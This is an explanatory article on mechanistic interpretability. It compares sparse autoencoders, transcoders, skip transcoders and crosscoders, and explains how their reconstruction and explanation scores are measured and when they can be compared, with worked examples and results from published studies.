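# Transcoders, crosscoders and sparse autoencoders compared by reconstruction and by interpretability

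## What does each kind of dictionary try to reconstruct?

A dictionary is a small model trained to rewrite a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are all dictionaries used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside networks. Researchers judge dictionaries by reconstruction and by interpretability. Reconstruction means how closely the dictionary's output matches the activity it should reproduce, and how well the network still works when that output replaces the original activity. Interpretability means whether a person or a language model can say what each unit of the dictionary responds to. Dictionaries often rank differently on the two criteria, partly because they do not all reconstruct the same thing.

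### Layers, neurons and superposition

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. Every layer changes that vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector and overwrite nothing. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer in essentially this form:

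$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

The MLP itself, in its standard form, is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

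The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one, the simple non-linear function $\sigma$ is applied to each number in it, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each number in the longer vector is a neuron. Since $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, neurons are natural candidates for units with their own meaning. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the network computes.

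In practice neurons are hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean concept, and they propose superposition as an explanation. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because one active concept looks like a faint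 trace of others. Interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

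Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this carries over to real language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call superposition a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also point out that dictionaries can find interpretable units where there is no superposition. So a dictionary of interpretable units doesn't prove the superposition hypothesis that motivated it. But all the dictionaries assume that a sparse sum of fixed directions approximates the network's activity well.

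### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations $x$ from one place in the network, for example the residual stream after layer 12. It computes $M$ numbers from it, with $M$ much larger than the length of $x$ and nearly all of the numbers zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

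$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the step that produces the zeros, $S$ penalizes activity that is not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent and has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The dot product of $x$ with the encoder vector determines whether the latent is active and how strongly. The decoder vector is multiplied by that strength and added to the sum.

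Many papers call these units features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2*, to distinguish the learned units from the concepts that the network is supposed to represent, because the two may not coincide. Their paper accompanies a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. The SAEs have between 16,000 and about a million latents, and training aimed for 10 to 150 active latents per token. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

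Without the limit on activity, a wide enough autoencoder could copy $x$ to its output with no error and learn nothing. With the limit, accuracy trades off against sparsity. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the description sparser typically makes it less faithful.

A transcoder has the same encoder, the same kind of sparsity step and the same decoder. Only the target changes. The vector $x$ is now the input of an MLP layer, and the output should match what the MLP makes of it. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, with $z$ for the latent activations:

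$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Copying the input does not help a transcoder, because it has to learn what the layer does. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) mainly criticize SAEs for compressing activations without modeling the function of the component that produced them.

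A transcoder has no exact counterpart among SAEs because its target differs from its input. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so it can share either the transcoder's input (the MLP's input) or its target (the MLP's output), but not both. Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs on the MLP's input when they compared latents by eye, because the encoder vectors of both dictionaries then lie in the same space. Paulo and colleagues used SAEs on the MLP's output.

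### How most latents stay at zero

Four methods account for nearly all the dictionaries in the comparisons:

- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the latent activations to the loss, so that training pushes weak activations down to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that $k$ is only an average and some tokens have more active latents than others.
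- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

The L1 penalty came first. It grows with the size of activations as well as their number, so training shrinks even the latents that should be active, and reconstruction suffers. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also lowers the penalty without changing the output or the number of active latents. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length one.

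The other methods avoid the shrinkage, but each has a drawback. TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, even when a token carries little information. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this rule and found that some tokens had a single active latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens a text, which contains hardly any information. After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold so that a token's latents do not depend on the rest of the batch. JumpReLU trains with a penalty on L0, but in its original form researchers cannot directly choose L0 in advance. They have to train several dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ and keep the one whose L0 is closest to their target. McDougall and colleagues avoided this by using a penalty that grows with the distance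 from a chosen L0.

Barez and colleagues warn that when a new design beats an SAE with an L1 penalty, part of the margin may come from the SAE's shrinkage rather than from a better dictionary. A comparison between an SAE and a transcoder is therefore cleaner when both use the same sparsity method. Dunefsky and colleagues used L1 for their transcoders, while Paulo and colleagues used TopK throughout, which is one reason not to compare numbers from the two papers directly.

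### One latent in a forward pass

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of hundreds or thousands, with no biases or normalisation. At the last token of a Polish surname, the MLP's input is $x = (3, 4, 0)$. These numbers are invented, but the example is based on a real transcoder latent. Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small for which the tokens with the strongest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

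Let the encoder vector be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the JumpReLU threshold 1. The dot product is

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 + 0 \times 0 = 5$$

which is above the threshold, so the latent is active with strength 5. At some other token, where the input is $(1, 0, 2)$, the dot product is 0.6 and the latent stays at zero. A plain ReLU would let that 0.6 through. To remove it, training would have to lower the bias, say to −1, and the 5 on the surname would drop to 4 along with it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this argument to explain why a separate threshold gives better reconstructions.

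The description so far applies both to a transcoder latent and to a latent from an SAE on the MLP's input, but the two differ in their decoder vectors.

In the SAE, the decoder vector has to help reconstruct the input vector. If the decoder vector is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the latent writes $5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0)$, which is exactly $x$. The encoder and decoder vectors refer to the same point in the network, and in this example they are identical. McDougall and colleagues start training their SAEs with the two vectors equal, then let them diverge.

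In the transcoder, the decoder vector helps produce the MLP's output. Suppose this vector is $(0, 0, 1)$, a direction that might stand for Poland in later layers. With an activation of 5, the latent writes $(0, 0, 5)$. If the real MLP output is $(0.2, 0, 4.8)$, the squared error is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. Adding the transcoder's output to the residual stream changes $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 5)$. The encoder vector describes what the latent detects before the MLP, and the decoder vector describes what it contributes afterward, so the two need not be similar. The encoder alone determines when the latent is active, so a list of the texts that activate it doesn't explain what it contributes to the output.

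This arrangement was the original reason to build transcoders. Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of components that together produce a behaviour, want to know how an early latent affects a later one. Take a transcoder latent in a later layer with encoder vector $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The surname latent's direct contribution to it, at the same token, is its strength times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later encoder vector:

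$$5 \times \big[(0,0,1)\cdot(0,0.6,0.8)\big] = 5 \times 0.8 = 4$$

Only the 5 depends on the text. The 0.8 is fixed once training ends and holds for every input. (Effects that pass through attention to other tokens need an extra term.)

With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, no constant describes how strongly a latent in the first affects a latent in the second, because the path runs through the MLP's own neurons and the influence changes from text to text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a single text, which shows that a latent for Polish surnames before the MLP activates some latent after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do. A transcoder does provide such a constant, but it describes the network only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP correctly.

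### Further types

A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The sparsity limit doesn't apply to this map, which leaves the latents free to reconstruct the nonlinear part of the layer's computation. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a set of jointly trained transcoders in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on CLTs. A crosscoder's latents jointly reconstruct activations from several layers or several models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders and treats SAEs and transcoders as special cases of them. Researchers train, or briefly retrain, an end-to-end dictionary so that the network's final output stays the same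 when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

Dictionaries that span layers are designed to avoid learning the same concept repeatedly. A concept that enters the residual stream early may stay there for many layers, and if each layer has its own SAE, each one learns the concept again. In a made-up example by Lindsey and colleagues, a stack of SAEs uses 13 latents to represent three concepts, while an ideal crosscoder uses three.

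| Dictionary | What it reads | What it must reproduce | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place: residual stream, attention output or MLP output | The same activations | Finding the concepts present at that place |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | That layer's output | Tracing circuits through MLP layers |
| Skip transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | That layer's output, with a linear map supplying part of it | As for the transcoder, with a closer match to the MLP |
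| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream, with each latent reading at one layer | The MLP outputs of all layers, with each latent writing to its own layer and later ones | Simpler circuits across the whole network |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models | All of those activations together | Following concepts across layers; comparing models |
| End-to-end dictionary | The same as the SAE or transcoder it builds on | The network's final output, often together with the local target | Latents that matter for the network's predictions |

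## What do the scores measure, and when can two of them be compared?

Because the dictionaries have different targets, two of them can have the same score but differ greatly in quality. Published comparisons usually give L0, one or two reconstruction measures, and an explanation score, which measures how well a written description of a latent predicts where it is active.

In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the dictionary's target at token $t$, which is the activations themselves for an SAE and the MLP's output for a transcoder. The dictionary's output is $\hat{y}_t$, the average target is $\bar{y}$, and the test text has $N$ tokens.

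### Sparsity and squared error

L0 counts every active latent equally, however weak its activation:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \#\{\, i : f_i(x_t) > 0 \,\}$$

Reconstruction error is the squared error divided by the variance of the target, and explained variance is the remainder:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{error}$$

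A perfect dictionary has an error of 0, and a dictionary that outputs the average target on every token has an error of 1. Some papers add cosine similarity:

$$\cos(y_t, \hat{y}_t) = \frac{y_t \cdot \hat{y}_t}{\lVert y_t \rVert\, \lVert \hat{y}_t \rVert}$$

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that cosine similarity depends on direction, not magnitude. If a dictionary gets every direction right but makes every output half as long as it should be, its cosine similarity is still 1, but its reconstruction error is 0.25 when the average target is zero.

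These reconstruction figures mean little without the L0 and the number of latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent per token. It would be a lookup table with one entry for each activation vector, and nobody would learn anything from it. The same researchers trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that reconstruction and explanation scores both generally rose with the number of latents. A higher L0 improved reconstruction but often reduced interpretability.

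A researcher who compares one dictionary at L0 = 30 with another at L0 = 90 may only be measuring the difference in L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves. In their experiments, the designs differed clearly in reconstruction below an L0 of 100, but most were about equal between 100 and 500.

Even L0 doesn't always measure the same quantity. The crosscoders in *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) use an average of 64 active latents per token to reconstruct the residual stream at eight depths. Eight separate SAEs, each with the same average, would have 512 active latents in total. But each crosscoder latent has eight decoder vectors, one for each depth, so both approaches sum 512 decoder vectors per token. Which count is fairer depends on whether the goal is to have few latents to interpret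 or a compact description of each layer.

### The same mistake on a different target

Take a transcoder for an MLP whose output has a variance of 1, and suppose that the transcoder leaves 0.3 of it unexplained. Its reconstruction error is 0.3. Now add the identity matrix to its skip connection, so that the input is passed straight through and added to the output. Paulo and colleagues point out that this simple step turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder". The target is now the residual stream after the layer, and the mistake is the same as before:

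$$\big(x + \text{MLP}(x)\big) - \big(x + \text{TC}(x)\big) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so its variance is much larger, say 20. The reconstruction error as a fraction of variance is then 0.3 / 20 = 0.015, so explained variance rises from 70% to 98.5% even though no latent has changed.

An SAE on the residual stream could also have an error of 0.015, but it would have reconstructed the whole vector from sparse latents, while the converted transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct most of it. Reconstruction errors are comparable only when the target is the same. A transcoder for an MLP layer and an SAE on that layer's output have the same target, even though only the SAE takes that output as its input.

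Crosscoders have several reconstruction targets at once. Demou and colleagues give a training loss that averages squared error over layers, so layers with large activations can hide poor reconstruction of the others. If two layers have variances of 1 and 20, and squared errors of 0.5 and 1, the crosscoder misses half of the variance in the first layer and 5% in the second, but the pooled error is 1.5 / 21, or about 7% of the total variance. Rescaling the layers to equal variance before training avoids this, but the resulting score can't be compared with one from unscaled activations.

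### Loss increase and loss recovered

Squared error treats all directions alike, though later layers may depend heavily on some and ignore others. Researchers therefore also test whether the network still works with the dictionary in place. They run text through the network and record its cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next. Then they run the text again with the dictionary's output patched in, meaning that it replaces the real activations. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the original loss, $H^*$ for the patched loss and $H_0$ for the loss when the activations are removed altogether:

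$$\text{loss increase} = H^* - H_{\text{orig}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Researchers remove activations in different ways. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation) to get a worst case for their transcoders. Karvonen and colleagues used zeros instead (zero ablation). Zero ablation usually does more damage because it also removes the constant part of the activations, which mean ablation keeps.

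Suppose the original loss is 3.00, the patched loss is 3.10 and the mean-ablated loss is 3.50. The loss increase is 0.10, and loss recovered is

$$\frac{3.10 - 3.50}{3.00 - 3.50} = \frac{-0.40}{-0.50} = 0.80$$

With the same loss increase of 0.10, other baselines give very different results (all the losses here are invented):

| What goes in place of the activations | $H_0$ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
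| The average MLP output | 3.50 | 0.80 |
| Zeros for the MLP output | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| Zeros for the whole residual stream | 11.00 | 0.99 |

Removing one MLP layer often does little harm to a network, because the residual stream carries the rest of the information past that layer. Removing the residual stream is more harmful because it discards everything that earlier layers computed. A residual-stream SAE with a loss recovered of 0.99 can therefore increase the network's loss as much as a transcoder with a loss recovered of 0.80.

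The loss increase needs no such baseline. It also doesn't change when someone adds the identity to a skip connection, since the network receives the same vectors either way. But it depends on the network, the test text and where the patch is made. Some papers, including the one by Paulo and colleagues, give it as a percentage of the original loss. An increase of 0.10 is 3.3% for a network with a loss of 3.00 and 5% for one with a loss of 2.00, so percentages from different networks aren't directly comparable. The amount of test text also varies. Paulo and colleagues used 0.5 million tokens, and Dunefsky and colleagues used 3.2 million.

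Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so a patch can rearrange the probabilities of all the other tokens without changing the score. Some evaluations also use the KL divergence between the original and patched predictions, which is sensitive to those changes.

### How researchers score explanations

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to read one by one, so usually one language model describes a latent and another checks the description on new text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues released a pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and both SAEBench and the later transcoder comparison build on it.

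They first ran 10 million tokens of text through the network, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active. Some latents drop out at this stage. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents per layer were never active and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Using longer stretches or text closer to the SAEs' training data reduced these shares.

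An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, then received 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active. The active tokens were highlighted, with their strengths listed below, and the explainer wrote a short description of what they had in common.

Finally, a scorer model received the description and a new set of passages. There were 100 in which the latent was active, spread evenly over its range of strengths, and 100 in which it was not. The scorer had one of these tasks:

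- In detection, it decides for each whole passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and it decides whether the marks are on tokens that fit the description.
- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token.

For detection and fuzzing the score is the share of correct answers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes this as a formula, with $a_m = 1$ if the latent is active in passage $m$, $a_m = 0$ if not, and $\hat{a}_m$ for the scorer's answer:

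$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_m = a_m]$$

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between a latent's predicted and actual activation strengths. It is the oldest of these tests and costs at least five times as much as the others, so researchers run it on fewer latents.

| Test | Chance level | Score with a random description | Sample in the 2024 pipeline | Sample in the 2025 transcoder comparison |
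|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.51 | 500 or more latents, 200 passages each | about 500 latents, 100 passages each |
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | 0.51 | 500 or more latents, 200 passages each | about 500 latents, 100 passages each |
| Simulation | 0 | not given | 800 latents, to compare it with the other tests | 50 latents, 50 active passages each |

A detection score of 0.75 is thus only halfway from guessing to perfect. The SAEs of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored about this, with medians of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. An SAE with random weights scored 0.55 and 0.54. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a harder baseline, SAEs trained on untrained networks. In many settings the explanation scores were similar to those from trained networks, so beating a random description is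 an easy test to pass.

The chance level of 0.5 also depends on having equal numbers of active and inactive passages. If the latent were active in one passage out of five, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right 80% of the time. Explanation scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same mix of passages.

### Why two explanation scores can disagree

A latent can score high on fuzzing and much lower on detection or simulation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a latent that was active mostly on the word "is", for which the explainer wrote a vague description about verbs that connect a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because the description fits many English sentences. Another latent, active on web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97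 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the latent.

Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.73 with detection and 0.75 with simulation, while detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues averaged detection and fuzzing in 2025, which seems a reasonable compromise, though the average hides cases like the "is" latent.

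A latent's score also depends on which passages the explainer sees. For one latent, the passages with the strongest activations led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to a broader description that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95. For another latent, the strongest passages led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a muddled one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. Wider sampling was better on average. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) addresses this dependence on passages by skipping the written description. In one of its tests, intruder detection, the judge sees several texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to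 find the one that doesn't.

The inactive passages are usually too easy to tell apart from the active ones. Most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage rarely contains the word that the latent responds to. The scorer can then do well with the description "the word *plus*" even if the latent is active only on certain uses of that word.

Small differences between scores may also be noise. *Group-SAE* (2024) scored only 64 latents per dictionary, compared with 500 in the comparisons above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench explanation test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculates that a difference of less than 0.016 between two single runs is unreliable.

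That threshold covers only the noise in scoring. Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of an SAE, three times each. The reconstruction metrics distinguished the versions, but the differences in explanation score were too small to separate from the variation between training runs. This is a reason to repeat training runs when two designs have similar explanation scores. It doesn't make squared error the better guide to interpretability because, as Chanin says, a stable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

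### What the explanation scores leave out

Detection, fuzzing and simulation test the encoder but not the decoder. Shuffling a transcoder's decoder vectors, so that each latent writes what another one used to write, would make the output useless. But every latent would still be active on the same tokens, so all the explanation scores would stay the same.

A latent can also have an obvious effect and a poor score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the network write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6. For such cases they devised intervention scoring, which changes the latent's activity while the network writes, then measures how much more likely the scorer rates the description given this output than given normal output. The strength of the change must be the same in every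 comparison, because a strong enough change makes any network repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones, but most comparisons of dictionaries do not include it.

An average score over randomly chosen latents also doesn't measure how much those latents contribute to the computation. A latent that is active once in a million tokens counts as much as one that is active in every sentence, unless researchers weight the scores by frequency. The reconstruction error, which is the part of the target that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, doesn't count at all. For circuits, replacement and completeness scores measure how much of the computation runs through that error.

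Neither reconstruction scores nor explanation scores show how much of a skip transcoder's output comes from its dense linear map. In an invented example, the map accounts for 60% of the variance of an MLP's output and the latents for another 20%, which leaves an error of 0.2. An ordinary transcoder for the same layer has an error of 0.3, and its latents have the same average explanation score. The skip transcoder has the better reconstruction score, but its explanations cover latents that produce only 20% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary transcoder. The real split is an open question. Paulo and colleagues suggest analysing the linear map by singular value decomposition, which would break it into separate directions, but leave that to future work.

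## Do transcoders and skip transcoders score better than sparse autoencoders?

Transcoder latents usually get higher explanation scores than the latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The results for reconstruction are mixed. Transcoders without a skip connection raised the network's loss no more than SAEs did in the first careful comparison, but raised it more in two later ones. Skip transcoders have matched or beaten SAEs on both criteria, although most of the evidence comes from one study.

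### The first comparison

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small and on the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. Each dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, so the ones for GPT-2 small had 24,576. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, so patching in either kind of dictionary replaced the same vector.

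Transcoders and SAEs were trained on three networks with a range of sparsity penalties, and each network's loss was plotted against L0. The transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs on all three networks, and the gap seemed to grow with network size.

The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage. Because computing power was limited, the researchers searched for a good learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) on transcoders only and used it for both. They tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each kind, but a learning rate that suits transcoders may leave an SAE with worse reconstruction than it could achieve. They acknowledge that other settings might have put the SAEs ahead. Their main claim is that researchers lose nothing by using transcoders.

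To compare interpretability, they took 50 random latents from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE in the same layer, and shuffled them. A human rater then looked at the passages that activated each latent most strongly, without knowing which dictionary it came from. This SAE was on the MLP's input, unlike the SAEs in the loss comparison. The two dictionaries had similar L0s (44 for the transcoder and 48 for the SAE) and similar patched losses (3.35 and 3.36).

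| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but active on a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

One interpretable latent was active on phrases describing short amounts of time. A "possibly interpretable" one seemed related to boredom. An uninterpretable one was active on mentions of WhatsApp, advertisement notices and a fragment of a word.

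The difference between 41 and 38 latents out of 50 is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be chance. The transcoder could have a real advantage of 10 or even 20 points, or the SAE could have a small one. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of latent are about equally interpretable.

The difference in single-token latents is harder to attribute to chance. A latent that is active on every occurrence of one token is easy to describe but gives little information beyond which token is present. Excluding these latents, the transcoder has 35 interpretable latents and the SAE has 22. A possible reason is that the MLP's input still contains the identity of the current token, which an SAE has to reconstruct along with everything else. A transcoder can leave out whatever the MLP doesn't use. Explanation scores don't penalize single-token latents,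 so comparing those scores alone would miss this difference.

### The second comparison

Paulo and colleagues used automated explanation scores instead of a human rater. They trained TopK dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, more than 130 times as many as in the 2024 study. All their SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. They trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, but only SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The fuzzing scores, detection scores and loss increases below are percentages.

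| Network, latents, k | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, k = 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, k = 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| | Transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | not given | 1.46 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
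| Pythia-410M, 65,536, k = 32 | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, k = 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, k = 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

With 32 active latents on Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder is more interpretable than the SAE, with a fuzzing score of 85.4 compared with 74.6. But its reconstruction is worse, increasing loss by 1.23% compared with 1.10% for the SAE.

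Researchers can also trade reconstruction for interpretability in SAEs by allowing fewer active latents. Going from 64 to 32 raised the SAE's fuzzing score by 2.8 points and its loss increase by 0.31 percentage points. At that rate, an SAE sparse enough to match the transcoder's loss increase of 1.23% would score about 76 on fuzzing, more than 9 points below the transcoder. The plain transcoder is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants to understand the latents.

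With 64 active latents, the transcoder's disadvantage looks much larger, with a loss increase of 1.46% compared with 0.79% for the SAE. But the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, although the extra latents should help it, as they helped the other two kinds. Perhaps training went badly in that run. The paper reports no repeat runs, so the 1.46% figure is weak evidence of how much worse transcoders are at reconstruction.

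The paper's appendix breaks the results down by layer. In the first layer of Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder and the SAE had the same loss increase. In the other five layers tested, the transcoder did slightly but consistently worse. Its loss increase was 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points higher, and it explained 1.6 to 3.2 points less of the variance.

The advantage in explanation scores is larger and appears on all three tests. It is also well above the noise Chanin measured by repeating one explanation test on the same SAE. Paulo and colleagues found that scores varied less among transcoder latents, and that explanations of transcoder latents stayed more accurate on weak activations. An explanation of an SAE latent often fits passages where the latent is strongly active but not those where it is weakly active, which suggests that the latent responds to more than the explanation covers.

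### What the skip connection adds

The linear map in a skip transcoder is an extra matrix, $W_{\text{skip}}$:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

At the start of training, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the average MLP output. The dictionary therefore outputs this average for every token, which gives a reconstruction error of 1.

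The argument for the extra matrix concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a linear map can produce output. An MLP with ReLU divides the space of inputs into many regions and applies a different linear map in each (plus a constant). These maps have a fairly high rank. A transcoder also applies one linear map for as long as the same latents stay active. If $A$ is the set of active latents, with encoder vectors $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$, a small change in the input changes the output according to the matrix

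$$J = \sum_{i \in A} d_i\, e_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{rank}(J) \le k$$

Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but with 32 active latents, the transcoder's output can respond to changes in at most 32 independent directions. A change at right angles to all 32 encoder vectors has no effect on the output unless it is large enough to activate a different latent. The real MLP may respond to many such changes. The skip connection adds $W_{\text{skip}}$, which can have any rank up to 768, to the transcoder's Jacobian $J$.

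A small example shows how this helps. Suppose an MLP halves its four-dimensional input and, whenever the text contains a date, also adds $(0, 0, 3, 0)$. On a date token with the input $(2, 4, 0, -2)$, the output is

$$(1, 2, 0, -1) + (0, 0, 3, 0) = (1, 2, 3, -1)$$

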